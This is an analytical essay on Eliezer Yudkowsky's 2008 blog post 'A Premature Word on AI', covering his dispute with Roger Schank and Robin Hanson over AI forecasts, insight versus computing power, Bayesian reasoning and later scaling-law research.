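# Eliezer Yudkowsky's "A Premature Word on AI" (2008)

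## The post and the exchange that prompted it

"A Premature Word on AI" is a blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence. He published it on 31 May 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors in human reasoning. In it he disputes a forecast by Roger Schank, a pioneer of AI research who had come to think that human-like machines were generations away. The economist Robin Hanson, who also wrote for the blog, had just quoted Schank's forecast with approval.

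Two terms recur in the exchange. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can handle the full range of problems people can. A program built only to play chess is not an AGI, however well it plays. Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's name for a general AI designed so that its goals are good for people. He considered it harder than building AGI alone, because it also requires getting the machine's goals right.

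Yudkowsky was 28 and worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small Californian nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He had no academic apprenticeship in AI or any other science. He writes in the post that he entered the field because he thought at the start that AGI was worth 150,000 lives a day, roughly the number of people who die daily worldwide. Hanson taught economics at George Mason University and had previously spent nine years in AI research. Schank was the oldest and most decorated of the three. He had made his name with programs meant to understand stories, and by 2008 he was an emeritus professor at Northwestern University and ran a company called Socratic Arts.

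In 2008, Yudkowsky was posting an essay on reasoning almost every day. Readers call these essays the Sequences because he wrote them in series, with each post building on the ones before it. The essays later moved to the site LessWrong, and an edited selection became the book *Rationality*.

### Schank's answer and Hanson's post

Each year the website Edge asks a large group of scientists and writers one question. The 2008 question was what they had changed their minds about, and why. Schank (2008), in *AI?*, answered that in the 1970s and 1980s he used to tell reporters that machines as smart as people would arrive within his lifetime. He called this "a safe answer since no one could ever tell me I was wrong". He no longer believed the prediction, and one reason he gave was that he had grown a lot older and the field was "barely closer to creating smart machines".

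Most of Schank's piece gives other reasons. Early researchers targeted chess and problem solving because these looked like intelligence, but Schank thought this was a mistake because people in general don't plan methodically the way chess players do. They learn constantly by being reminded of earlier experiences that help with the present one, and they index those experiences unconsciously. This is hard to program because nobody can report how they do it. Schank blamed this problem for the failure of expert systems, which were programs that stored a specialist's knowledge as a long list of explicit rules. Human experts get faster as they learn more, but these programs got slower with every added rule. He added that a truly intelligent machine would need to dream, have intuitions that turned out well, and have a personality that came from its own goals instead of being installed.

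So he proposed a different aim for the field, which he called Specialized Intelligences: machines expert in only one area. One would cover every shipping accident that ever happened and its cause. Another would cover every instructive sales story, and a third would help presidents by finding past government decisions that bear on the present one. He concluded that AI "in the traditional sense" would not come in his lifetime or his grandson's. He allowed that a new kind of machine intelligence might one day be smarter than people, but not for a long time.

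Hanson quoted a heavily cut version of this answer in late May, in a post titled "A.I. Old-Timers". He kept Schank's old promise to reporters, his change of mind, the specialised machines and the forecast, but left out the passages on chess, unconscious learning, expert systems and dreaming. Anyone who knew Schank's view only from Overcoming Bias would have seen a prediction with hardly any argument for it. Yudkowsky's reply asks what Schank's forecast is based on, but doesn't address any of the reasons Hanson left out.

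Hanson wrote that Schank's opinion was close to the one he had held after his own nine years in the field. He made an exception for "uploads", human minds copied from brains into computers, which he treated as a separate route. He had recently met the roboticist Rodney Brooks and Peter Norvig, a research director at Google and co-author of the standard AI textbook, at a gathering called Google Foo Camp. Brooks told him that the two had tried politely, without much success, to explain the same view at a Singularity Summit, a conference organised by Yudkowsky's institute. The singularity is the hypothetical point at which machines overtake human intelligence and begin to drive events. Hanson also quoted the science fiction writer Greg Egan, who had compared most enthusiasts for such ideas to a religious cult that credits self-modifying AI with "magical powers". Finally, he pointed to the June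 issue of the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, which was devoted to the singularity and largely sceptical about it.

Hanson then turned to his disagreement with Yudkowsky, which was narrower than the earlier discussion might suggest. Yudkowsky put great weight on an AI's ability to alter its own design more finely and easily than people can alter theirs. Hanson partly agreed. People can reorganise their institutions, train themselves in new habits of thought and, in principle, cut into their own brain cells, but he accepted that a program with a well-chosen modular structure might do better. He thought it unlikely on its face, however, that someone would soon write software that let a single computer improve itself so fast that within a few months humanity's fate depended on whether it felt friendly. He thought many other large barriers stood in the way of such growth, though he did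 not list them. He was happy for somebody to work on the possibility ("sure why not Eliezer"), but he worried that too many people treated it as the default future.

Hanson kept adding to this post, and readers can easily mistake the additions for part of what Yudkowsky was answering. The first addition sets out what Hanson called the old-timer view, the opinion of experienced AI researchers that general AI needs very many small innovations and is far off. Hanson pointed to that passage in the comments under Yudkowsky's reply, so he may well have written it after reading the reply. He certainly wrote the second addition after the reply, because it quotes a comment in which Yudkowsky called the elders of the field formidable old warriors with obsolete weapons. Hanson bet that in twenty years Yudkowsky's estimate of the best age for judging such matters would have risen by twenty years.

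### Why Yudkowsky thought he was writing too early

Yudkowsky opened his reply by warning that he was "not really ready" to write about AI. He called the post "premature" because he had spent months preparing his readers for the subject and did not think he had finished.

The post came at the end of a long series of essays that had started on 9 April with quantum physics. According to Yudkowsky's guide to the series, *The Quantum Physics Sequence* (2008), the first essays explain the physics and the next group defends the many-worlds interpretation, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch of reality. Yudkowsky held that the known evidence already settled the matter in favour of many worlds and that the argument should have ended fifty years earlier. He then asked how a field full of brilliant people could have missed this.

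He answered that scientific method and correct reasoning are different things. The rules of science let a person believe any hypothesis that no experiment has yet refuted, since experiments will eventually show which ones are wrong. Bayesian reasoning, which treats beliefs as probabilities and revises them by a fixed rule as evidence comes in, is stricter, because it allows exactly one right degree of belief for the evidence a person has. The difference hardly matters when a decisive experiment is available, but it matters a great deal to someone choosing which idea to spend ten years on. The last essays of the run, from late May, use Einstein as an example of someone who found the right theory from very little evidence, and Yudkowsky insists that this was a skill, not a superpower. "Einstein's Superpowers" appeared on 30 May, the day before the post on AI.

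In the post, Yudkowsky told readers to imagine how odd his words on AI would sound without the Einstein essays, and how odd those would have sounded without the ones on many worlds. He spoke of "inferential distances", the number of steps of argument between what a reader already accepts and the claim being made. He was about to tell a celebrated expert that his forecast had no basis, on a question that no experiment could settle for decades, and to suggest that the way forward in AI was theoretical insight like Einstein's. A reader who trusts experts by default and thinks that progress means running more experiments would reject both claims at once, and Yudkowsky presumably had those assumptions in mind. PeerInfinity makes a similar point about the physics in *The Quantum Physics Sequence*, a LessWrong wiki page with the same title as the guide, which calls the physics "not dispensable reading"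 although the reasons are hard to explain in advance.

But the preparation depends on a single worked example of experts going wrong, and physicists have not conceded that they were wrong. Yudkowsky acknowledges in his guide that his side has yet to explain why the probabilities of quantum outcomes take the form they do. The preparation therefore gives readers who think the interpretation of quantum mechanics is still an open question much less reason to doubt Schank.

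A commenter called Venkat, who had trained in control theory, replied that the post was not premature at all. Venkat had almost unsubscribed because of the physics series, and this was the first post Venkat had paid serious attention to. Another commenter, Phil Goetz, took "Einstein sequence", perhaps jokingly, to mean an identifier for observations from the Einstein observatory.

Yudkowsky labelled the post a follow-up to two others, one by Hanson and one of his own, *Do Scientists Already Know This Stuff?* (2008), which had appeared on 17 May. A commenter had objected that working scientists learn how to form good hypotheses during their training, even if no textbook describes the skill. Yudkowsky saw no sign of this. He gave the example of the physicist Roger Penrose, who holds that quantum gravity causes consciousness. The idea has testable consequences, so it passes the usual check,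 but accepting it doesn't help anyone predict anything new about how a brain thinks. Yudkowsky uses the term "mysterious answer" for an explanation that names a cause without improving our predictions. He doubted that any thesis adviser had warned Penrose against such answers.

The same essay, written two weeks before Yudkowsky replied to Hanson, discusses scientists whom journalists ask to describe life in 2050. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone had taught them about the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a story more believable as it gains detail, even though each added detail makes it less probable. When he then accused Schank of making up a forecast to have something to tell reporters about 2050, he was applying a complaint he already had.

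Despite these ties, the post is not quite part of the Sequences proper. Yudkowsky's quantum guide, published eleven days later, does not include it, and riceissa lists it in *Eliezer Yudkowsky's non-sequence posts on LessWrong*.

### The argument in brief

Yudkowsky argues that building a general intelligence is frightening because nobody knows what to do next, and that researchers escape the fear by writing chess programs or by blaming past failures on a lack of computing power, which he counts as a mysterious answer. He thinks real progress comes from core insight, his term for grasping the structure that makes a method work, such as the laws of probability, rather than merely finding a method that seems to work. His two examples are Bayesian probability and Judea Pearl's mathematics of cause and effect, but he says that they are far from enough and that universities are badly set up to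 look for the rest. In reply to Schank, he argues that humans built guns, skyscrapers and space shuttles without a special adaptation for any of them. If nothing in the brain is magic, he says, someone can and will build a machine with the same general ability, whatever specialised programs exist beside it. He adds that Schank cannot know how long undone research will take. Not knowing how to build such a machine should widen an estimate towards sooner as well as later, and large theoretical advances can arrive without warning. He also argues that the evolution of humans from earlier apes is evidence against the idea that human-level intelligence takes exponentially growing amounts of computing power or programming.

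Someone could accept every step of this and still side with Hanson. He doubted that one machine would get far ahead of the whole world in a few months by rewriting itself, but he had not called general AI impossible. An AGI might be possible, come as a surprise, and then improve at a pace that other people and machines could match. Yudkowsky defends the possibility of general AI and a view of how research advances, but he offers no argument in the post about the speed of self-improvement. He closes by referring readers to a longer paper.

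Yudkowsky and Hanson's main debate on that question began in mid-November 2008, more than five months after this post. It is usually known as the foom debate, where "foom" means a very fast rise of one AI system to great power through improving itself. Yudkowsky's "Recursive Self-Improvement" and "Hard Takeoff" date from 1 and 2 December, according to riceissa's list. The book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the two men's essays. The May 2008 exchange was an early, smaller argument, and the two sides had not yet agreed on what question they were debating.

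Nearly all of the post concerns how anyone comes to understand intelligence well enough to build it, which is an earlier problem than making an AI friendly. Yudkowsky doesn't explain how to make an AI friendly, and he mentions Friendly AI only occasionally: as the "superproblem" he moved on to after AGI, as a task that other AGI researchers protest would be too difficult, and as a reason to keep the number of people on such a project small. The LessWrong wiki's one-line summary is therefore a poor guide to the post. MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] A Premature Word on AI* copied it out when the site was rereading the old essays in order. According to the summary, Yudkowsky argues against the notion that making a friendly general AI is "an insurmountable problem", but neither Schank nor Hanson had said that it was.

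## The claim that AI advances by insight and not by computing power

Yudkowsky starts by arguing that fear drives researchers to work on chess programs or complain about weak computers. Both let them avoid the search for a core insight, which he describes as sitting in front of a blank sheet of paper with no idea what to write.

This is a guess about motives, and a researcher who blames weak computers out of fear might still be right. Yudkowsky's case therefore depends more on his other argument, that "computing power" is a mysterious answer. His test is whether an explanation changes what you expect to see. Learning Pearl's mathematics of cause and effect gave him a rush of detailed understanding, but "computing power causes intelligence" brings nothing like that, even in hindsight. It doesn't help you work out why a supercomputer that forecasts the weather can't hold a conversation. He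 has the same complaint about "knowledge", "complexity" and "emergence".

The view Yudkowsky was attacking, that AI advances through computing power, did exist, though Schank didn't blame weak computers in his Edge answer and Hanson replied in the comments that experienced researchers gave computing power only moderate weight. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the brain does about ten trillion operations a second and expected human-level AI around 2010, when supercomputers would match it. Supercomputers reached that speed several years early, and no general AI followed.

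### Probability and causal graphs

Yudkowsky offers two examples of real understanding, probability theory and Pearl's causal graphs, and one small case is enough to show both.

Suppose you think a bridge is equally likely to be open or closed. Ann, who is right about such things four times out of five, tells you it is closed. She is four times as likely to say this if the bridge is closed than if it is open, so the odds that it is closed rise from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80%. Ben, who is just as reliable, went to look for himself and tells you the same. His report multiplies the odds by four again, to 16:1, or 94%. But if Ben only repeated what Ann told him, he would have said "closed" whether she was right or wrong, so his report adds no evidence and the probability stays at 80%.

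An older method, "certainty factors", gets this wrong. Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan invented it in the mid-1970s for MYCIN, an expert system for meningitis and blood infections, and it became standard in rule-based programs (Heckerman, 2016, *The Certainty-Factor Model*). Under the original definition, a positive certainty factor is the share of your remaining doubt that a piece of evidence removes. Ann's report takes you from 50% to 80%, removing 30 of the 50 points of doubt, so its factor is 0.6. MYCIN combined two positive factors a and b by the rule a + b(1 − a). Two factors of 0.6 therefore make 0.84, which takes you from 50% to 92% whether Ben looked at the bridge or copied Ann. That is nearly right if he looked, but much too high if he copied her.

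Heckerman (2013) found another fault in the original definition, which is that the result can depend on the order in which evidence is applied. His paper, *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, dates from the 1980s but was posted online much later. Suppose the starting belief is 40%, and one piece of evidence has a factor of 0.7 and another a factor of −0.5. Applying the favourable evidence first gives 41%, while applying it last gives 76%. Heckerman fixed this by redefining the factors in terms of odds. In one version, two factors of 0.6 combine to 0.88, which corresponds exactly to the 94% that Bayes' rule gives. But the fix works only if the pieces of evidence are independent of each other once you know the truth, so people who thought they were avoiding probability theory had been making a strong assumption about probabilities.

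That supports Yudkowsky's remark that certainty factors are appealing but never quite work right. But they did work tolerably well. Shortliffe and Buchanan defended them by showing that MYCIN performed as well as human experts, and in the case Heckerman plotted, MYCIN's rule and his corrected one differed by only a few percent. Shortliffe, who co-invented certainty factors, later concluded with Heckerman in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* that graphs based on probability theory overcome many of the old method's limitations.

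Yudkowsky also thinks there is no real choice about using probability, and he cites the Dutch book argument. Someone who puts the chance of rain at 60% and the chance of no rain at 60% should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. The tickets cost $1.20 together and exactly one pays out, so the buyer loses 20 cents whatever the weather. Any set of betting prices that breaks the rules of probability exposes the bettor to a sure loss. Cox's theorems, named after the physicist Richard Cox, reach a similar result without bets. They show that any numerical scale of plausibility that meets certain consistency conditions is equivalent to probability, though philosophers dispute those conditions. Computing power still matters, because exact answers in a large, complicated problem can take more computing than anyone has.

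Pearl's graphs show why Ben's report adds evidence in one case and not in the other. If both people looked at the bridge, one arrow runs from the bridge to Ann's report and another from the bridge to Ben's. If Ben copied Ann, one arrow runs from the bridge to her report and another from her report to his. No arrow runs directly from the bridge to Ben's report, so once you have heard Ann, you learn nothing more about the bridge from Ben. You can also use the arrows to work out what happens if somebody interferes. If you bribe Ann to say "closed", the bridge stays as it was, but Ben will also say "closed" if he copies her. If he looks for himself, the bribe won't affect his report.

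Missing arrows also save a lot of work. A full table of probabilities for one disease and thirty yes-or-no symptoms has more than two billion entries. If the disease causes each symptom separately, 61 numbers are enough. Yudkowsky contrasts these graphs with "default logics", systems of rules that hold unless an exception applies. One such rule is that birds fly unless they are penguins, have broken wings, and so on. He thought researchers who didn't know the graphs would go on adding special cases forever.

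He says that both insights together are far from sufficient, and the history of Bayesian networks, the probabilistic form of these graphs, supports him. Charniak (1991) described them as popular among AI researchers who worked on uncertainty, but seventeen years later nobody had built a general AI with them. Charniak's account fits less well with Yudkowsky's picture of how such insights arrive. Charniak thought Pearl's 1988 book was the best summary of the method but called the ideas "a product of many hands", whereas Yudkowsky's advice amounts to "try to be Judea Pearl or Laplace". Yudkowsky also complains that universities favour projects that reliably end in a publication. He quotes a joke by the AI pioneer John McCarthy that the field needed 1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and 0.3 Manhattan Projects. Yudkowsky crosses out the Manhattan Project, because he thinks so many people would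 be a security risk, and adds 1.5 Maxwells and 0.2 Faradays instead.

### What larger networks showed

Deep learning is the obvious difficulty for this claim. It uses neural networks, which are programs with up to billions of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts these numbers through repeated small corrections. In 2019 Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, drew a lesson from deep learning's success in a short essay called "The Bitter Lesson". He argued that researchers kept building their own knowledge into programs, but that general methods that made better use of growing computing power always did better in the end. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

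Sutton and Yudkowsky partly agree. Sutton was criticizing programs filled with human knowledge about one subject, and Yudkowsky didn't think such programs would lead to general AI either. Sutton's approach also still requires somebody to find a general method that keeps improving. The two disagree about what to do next. Sutton thought the contents of minds were too complicated for researchers to write down and that programs should discover them, whereas Yudkowsky wanted the builders to understand what they were building.

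A year later Jared Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, measured how much language models improve with more computing power. Language models are networks that learn to predict the next word or piece of a word in a text. The team trained models of many different sizes and found a scaling law, a formula for how prediction error falls as computing power, data or model size grows. For computing power the exponent was about 0.05, so ten times the computing power multiplies the error by 10 to the power −0.05, or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. The next tenfold increase cuts another 11% from what remains, and halving the error takes about a million times as much computing power.

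In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers had been using their computing power inefficiently. Their model Chinchilla outperformed a model four times its size that used about the same amount of computation, because they trained Chinchilla on more than four times as much text. Knowing how to use computing power better thus brought a substantial improvement without requiring more of it.

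A scaling law is not a mysterious answer by Yudkowsky's own test, because it makes a precise prediction that can fail. OpenAI used one to forecast the final error of its model GPT-4 from training runs with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. But a scaling law predicts error, which is not the same as ability. Some error is unavoidable, because nobody can foresee which of two synonyms a writer will pick. Hoffmann's formula puts this unavoidable error at 1.69 units, so a fall from 2.2 to 1.96 is only 11% of the total but nearly half of what training could ever remove. Small improvements also compound over a long task. A program that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes a hundred-step task 13% of the time, and at 99% it finishes 37% of the time. So a developer can use a scaling law to predict a model's error without knowing what the model will be able to do, or how.

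The post conflates whether computing power explains intelligence with whether a lack of it held AI back. A fire can go out for lack of oxygen, even though "oxygen" is a poor explanation of how burning works. Yudkowsky's argument about mysterious answers addresses only the first question. The claim that machines were too weak has held up well. By 1986, researchers had the basic method for training neural networks with several layers, but networks of this broad kind came to dominate image recognition only after 2012, when they could run on fast graphics chips and learn from over a million labelled photographs.

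Weak machines were only part of the trouble. In a 2021 dialogue about forecasts that use biology to estimate when AI will arrive, Yudkowsky recalled the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict people's film ratings. The winning entry in 2007 averaged 107 separate models. Training one much bigger model wouldn't have helped, he wrote, because wider networks gained little and deeper ones didn't work. Nobody yet had a standard way to get better answers by using far more computing power. He also treated the amount of computing power AI needs as falling as its builders learn more. I think the 2008 post should have made that claim, since it leaves room for both insight and computing power.

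### Whether trained networks follow Bayes' rule

The best defence of the post relies on Yudkowsky's description of probability as a "forced implicit structure in cognitive engines". On this reading, any system that predicts well must behave roughly as if it weighed evidence by Bayes' rule, even if its builders never thought about Bayes. The success of deep learning would then not be a counterexample, and researchers who look inside a good network should find something like the bridge calculation.

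Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, set out the proof that the predictor with the lowest average error on a family of tasks is the one that applies Bayes' rule. The proof doesn't show that any real network learns to do this, so they tested small transformers, the kind of network behind modern language models. In one task, a secret code matched each of 20 inputs to a different one of 20 outputs, and the network saw the pairs one at a time. Each pair rules out one output for the remaining inputs, so the exact uncertainty at every step is easy to calculate. There are about 2.4 billion billion such codes, far too many to memorise. The exact uncertainty starts at 4.3 bits, and on 2,000 new codes the transformer's uncertainty differed from the exact value by 0.003 bits on average.

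Plain networks of the same size, which received the whole sequence at once, missed by 1.85 bits. The LSTM, an older design, did well on the codes but, unlike transformers, failed to track a hidden state that kept changing. Size alone can't explain these differences, and Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the design matters too. This supports Yudkowsky's claim about insight, but the history fits his claim less well, because the Google researchers who introduced the transformer in 2017 were trying to improve machine translation, and the Bayesian account of why it works came years later.

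Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, looked at how a network does the calculation. They trained 45 tiny transformers, each with 4,051 adjustable numbers, on symbols that stood for a cause and its two effects. In one setting, each effect matched the cause 80% of the time, so the right answers are the same 80% and 94% as with Ann and Ben. They found a direction of activity inside the networks that stood for the belief about the cause, and a later step that strengthened this belief when the two effects agreed. When they changed the belief, the predictions for the cause and the other effect both shifted about as Bayes' rule requires. This is better evidence than correct answers alone, because it shows that the network uses the belief.

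The networks did worse on combinations that the researchers had left out of training. When two effects agreed, the networks became more confident, but not confident enough. Mohammadpour and Franke warn that their results don't carry over directly to large models. They also note that the networks could not have recovered the hidden variable's exact causal role, because different causal graphs can produce the same observations. So these experiments support Yudkowsky on probability more than on causality.

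Even if Yudkowsky showed that every good predictor ends up roughly Bayesian, his argument would still have a gap, because knowing Bayes' rule doesn't tell a builder which network to try. Probability theory can describe what a working mind does even if people didn't use it to build that mind.

### The argument from human evolution

Near the end of the post, Yudkowsky uses human evolution to argue against the idea that reaching human-level intelligence takes exponentially growing amounts of computing power or programming time. Natural selection, working through random mutation and without foresight, got from something like a chimpanzee to a human in several million years, with a brain only about three times as large. He reasons that if each further gain in intelligence had been many times harder than the last, such a blind process should have stalled.

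Hanson replied that he didn't know who had made the claim Yudkowsky was attacking. Other commenters thought that culture explained much of human progress. Julian pointed out that people with modern bodies lived for about 150,000 years without a hint of culture, and that some groups still used stone tools in the twentieth century. Poke argued that swords and guns came from contact between societies and from new tools building on old ones, and saw no need to explain them by general intelligence as well. Bambi listed the inputs as hundreds of millions of years of improvement in animal brains, followed by a hundred thousand years and a hundred billion human lives.

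Those inputs matter because, if the achievement to explain is the space shuttle, the resources behind it include enormous population growth as well as the human brain. Yudkowsky conceded Julian's facts but held to his conclusion about evolution. He could reasonably answer that chimpanzees raised among people don't pick up human language or engineering. Something about the human brain makes culture possible, and evolution needed fairly few resources to produce it. But this is much better evidence that the step from ape to human took few resources than that all the progress to modern science did.

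Scaling laws resemble the pattern Yudkowsky denied, since each 11% cut in error takes ten times as much computing. They can be reconciled with evolution's results because they measure error, while evolution's results show up as abilities. At an exponent of 0.05, tripling the computing power cuts error by only about 5%. Nobody knows whether brains follow a similar formula, but if they did, the gap between chimpanzees and people might be a small difference in error with very large consequences.

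This argument is in tension with his 2021 dialogue, where he dismisses attempts to forecast AI from the amount of computation that evolution used, because engineers and evolution use computation so differently. He compares such forecasts to predicting AI from the fact that a brain runs on 20 watts. The 2008 argument is more modest, since one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that exponential growth is always required. But it gives little guidance about how much computing power a particular kind of AI will need.

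### Yudkowsky's later view of scaling

By 2021 Yudkowsky accepted that "Stack More Layers", his name for making networks bigger, had removed a large part of the need for knowledge. He still expected the gains from this approach to run out. He mostly suspected that the exact design of OpenAI's GPT models, scaled up to the supposed size of a human brain, would level off "not very far beyond the GPT-3 level", and he guessed that it would behave like a GPT-4 and not much better.

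Soon after GPT-4 came out in March 2023, Yudkowsky told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that it had got further than he thought stacking layers would go. He added that other improvements might have contributed, since OpenAI hadn't revealed the design. But he no longer trusted his old expectation, and said he would not rule out that a GPT-6 would end the world. Later models went well beyond GPT-4, but they aren't a clean test of his 2021 guess, because developers changed their training methods as well as the size of their networks.

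He also told Patel that GPT-4 had stayed in a strange, nearly human range for longer than he had pictured, though he said this had changed his model of intelligence "Very little". Later in the interview he described a bigger change of mind, saying he had once expected an intelligent machine to contain several specialised systems like the brain's visual cortex. He said that simply adding layers had succeeded first because people are such bad programmers, and that this update made the outlook grimmer. What programs learned had become harder to interpret even as the programs themselves became simpler to write, and he thought researchers understood the goals of AlphaZero, a game-playing program from 2017, much better than those of a large language model.

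## The case against Roger Schank's forecast

Yudkowsky answers Schank by asking what Schank thinks he knows about research that nobody has done yet, and how he thinks he knows it. Any forecaster should have to answer that question. Yudkowsky then gives his own argument, some steps of which are considerably stronger than others.

Yudkowsky starts from the fact that people build skyscrapers, guns and DNA synthesisers, although evolution never adapted them to these tasks. If nothing in the brain is magic, he says, "the combined trick of it can be recreated in purer form". A brain is a physical object with general intelligence, so physical objects can have it. But "purer form" also implies that engineers can separate the brain's general ability from everything else a brain does, and that doesn't follow. One commenter granted that AI should be possible in principle but asked why anyone expected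 to work it out "on any time frame worth discussing", when nobody understood even the brain of a nematode worm. That worm has 302 neurons, and biologists published a map of their connections in 1986.

Yudkowsky next argues that if a machine smarter than people can be built, someone will build it. This is the weakest part of his reply to Schank, because it needs a premise about time and he supplies none. If there is a fixed chance each year that somebody succeeds, success is nearly certain in the long run, provided people keep trying, can afford it and don't ban it. The chance of success reaches one half after 17 years if the yearly chance is 4%, and after 69 years if it is 1%. Yudkowsky's claim is true in both cases, and Schank had more or less agreed with it, since he allowed that such a machine might appear one day.

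Yudkowsky adds that if people build both shipping programs and a machine with at least human ability, the machine will dominate the course of history. That is a good reason to pay attention to general AI, but someone who expects it in 200 years can agree and still spend a whole career on shipping programs.

The disagreement about dates therefore depends on Yudkowsky's claim that Schank would have to know the best solution to know the minimum time it would take. He is right about minimums, but a forecast needn't be a minimum. An insurer can predict fairly well how many customers will die next year without knowing what will kill any particular one. But the insurer has records of millions of past deaths, and nobody has a record of past inventions of general AI. Schank would have needed a substitute, such as the usual time from a research idea to a working system. In *Four Time Scales for Technology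 Development and Deployment*, Brooks estimates that it takes ten to twenty years, and sometimes longer, to get from a new idea to a solid laboratory demonstration. Even then, a forecaster could only use this estimate to set a date if they knew that the crucial idea wasn't already ten years old.

Schank did give reasons in his full answer, mostly about how hard it is to program knowledge that people use unconsciously. These reasons count against hand-written rules, but much less against a program that learns such knowledge from examples. They also don't support any specific number of years.

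Yudkowsky concludes that Schank was doing "sloppy futurism". He thinks Schank made an exciting prediction, grew disappointed, and then made a gloomier one to match his mood. This is a guess about motives, like the earlier claim about frightened researchers. Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, defended the guess in the comments because Schank had called his old promise a safe answer. Hanson replied that an older man can blame his younger self for sloppiness that the younger man wasn't aware of. Yudkowsky conceded that both readings were possible, but relied on a strong prior belief that most people make something up when asked about AI fifty years ahead. Hanson answered that, with such a prior, nothing in the quoted text could have changed Yudkowsky's mind.

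### Widening an estimate in both directions

Yudkowsky advises that the less you know about a problem, the wider your range of estimates for when it will be solved should be, both earlier and later. AI feels hard because nobody knows how to build it, and he thinks people mistake that ignorance for knowledge that AI is far away.

Suppose two forecasters in 2008 both think there is a 50% chance of AGI within 50 years. Both use a log-normal distribution, a bell curve over the logarithm of the waiting time, so a wait of less than half the median is as likely as a wait of more than double the median. One forecaster is 80% sure that the wait will be between 31 and 80 years, and the other is 80% sure that it will be between 10 and 250 years.

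| 80% range | Chance of arrival within 18 years | Chance of a wait beyond 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 31 to 80 years | 0.3% | 3% |
| 10 to 250 years | 21% | 29% |

On the logarithmic scale, 18 years is 2.8 standard deviations below the median for the first forecaster but only 0.8 for the second. If AGI arrives within 18 years, the second forecaster will have given that outcome nearly 80 times as much probability as the first. If it doesn't, the first will have done better, but only by having given that outcome a probability of 99.7% rather than 79%. So a forecaster who gives a narrow range has much more to lose by being wrong than to gain by being right.

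The advice doesn't specify where the middle of the range should be. A commenter on one of the follow-up posts asked Yudkowsky why the extreme difficulty of AGI, which he stressed, wasn't a reason to expect it later. It is a reason to raise the median, but ignorance still justifies widening the range around it. Someone with a median of 100 years and an equally wide range, 20 to 500 years, would still give a 9% chance of arrival within 18 years.

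Yudkowsky didn't follow his own advice in the post, which contains no dates or percentages for AGI. When LessWrong readers reread the post in 2012, one quoted his description of careful futurism, with its confidence intervals and checks for bias, and wished somebody would apply it to the community's own predictions about AGI. In 2008, by contrast, the philosopher Nick Bostrom put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%.

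### Breakthroughs without warning

Yudkowsky also argues that theoretical breakthroughs can be arbitrarily large and can arrive without warning, even if the signs look obvious afterwards. He contrasts this with building a star out of hydrogen atoms, which physicists know would take a colossal amount of work because they understand stars.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, made a similar distinction between "grind" and "insight". People can estimate grind, which takes mainly labour and money, fairly well. Their example of insight was proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out. They asked how anyone could estimate the time to a proof, and took the conjecture's age as a hint that one wasn't imminent. They considered AI even harder to predict, because mathematicians could at least state exactly what they were trying to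 prove.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post disagreed that big advances come unannounced. Decades before the atomic bomb, scientists knew that the sun ran on an enormous source of energy, and Ada Lovelace saw the potential of general-purpose computers a century before anyone could build them. The commenter argued that if AI were close to such a leap, the people making the best Bayesian systems, such as Sebastian Thrun's self-driving cars, should be able to sense it and say something specific about it. Another commenter quoted Einstein as saying in 1932 that there was no sign that nuclear energy would ever be obtainable. Einstein knew that the energy existed, but he didn't foresee that physicists would run the first controlled chain reaction ten years later.

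Brooks has since provided a better test. In January 2018, after 42 years in the field, he predicted that the next big thing in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that papers on it already existed. Brooks (2026) counts this as correct in his yearly review of his forecasts, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, because large language models took off in 2023 and the paper introducing the transformer dates from June 2017. That scoring is generous, since language models are a form of deep learning. He also admits that he had no idea it would be language models, so he couldn't have picked out the paper that mattered. The commenter was right that signs can exist, though they may be of little use beforehand, as Yudkowsky argued.

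### The quarrel over deference

Hanson was less concerned with these arguments than with who should defer to whom. He pointed out that Schank, Brooks and Norvig had celebrated achievements and far more experience than Yudkowsky in trying to build general AI. In Hanson's view, Schank was trying to sum up what this experience had taught him about rates of progress, and naturally found his reasons hard to put into words. This defence fits Schank's own theory of expertise, in which people reason unconsciously and find explanations later.

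Yudkowsky replied that knowing about minds doesn't make someone an authority on AI six decades ahead, just as knowing physics didn't make Einstein an authority on whether an impersonal deity created the universe. He also thought Schank's tools were obsolete. Schank belonged to a school whose programs used what Yudkowsky called "suggestively named LISP tokens", symbols whose labels had meaning only for the programmer. Hanson objected that these supposedly outdated men were alive and writing at the same time as Yudkowsky.

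Yudkowsky admitted that the charge of obsolete tools didn't fit Norvig, whom he called a powerful mind with "modern arms and armor". He suggested that they discuss that disagreement instead, but they never did, so the strongest case for deference went unanswered.

Hanson suspected Yudkowsky of favouring his own age group. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't think the young were more trustworthy in general. He expected to pass his own "expiration date" at forty, though he has kept making public predictions about AI since reaching that age in 2019. He described his essays as letters to successors who would be 15 to 17 when they read them. His main defence was expertise. He wouldn't argue with Thrun about mobile robots or with Norvig about search, but he considered himself the specialist on self-improving AI. This is a reasonable answer to Hanson's doubts about self-improvement, but a weaker one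 to Schank, who was predicting the progress of a field he had worked in for forty years.

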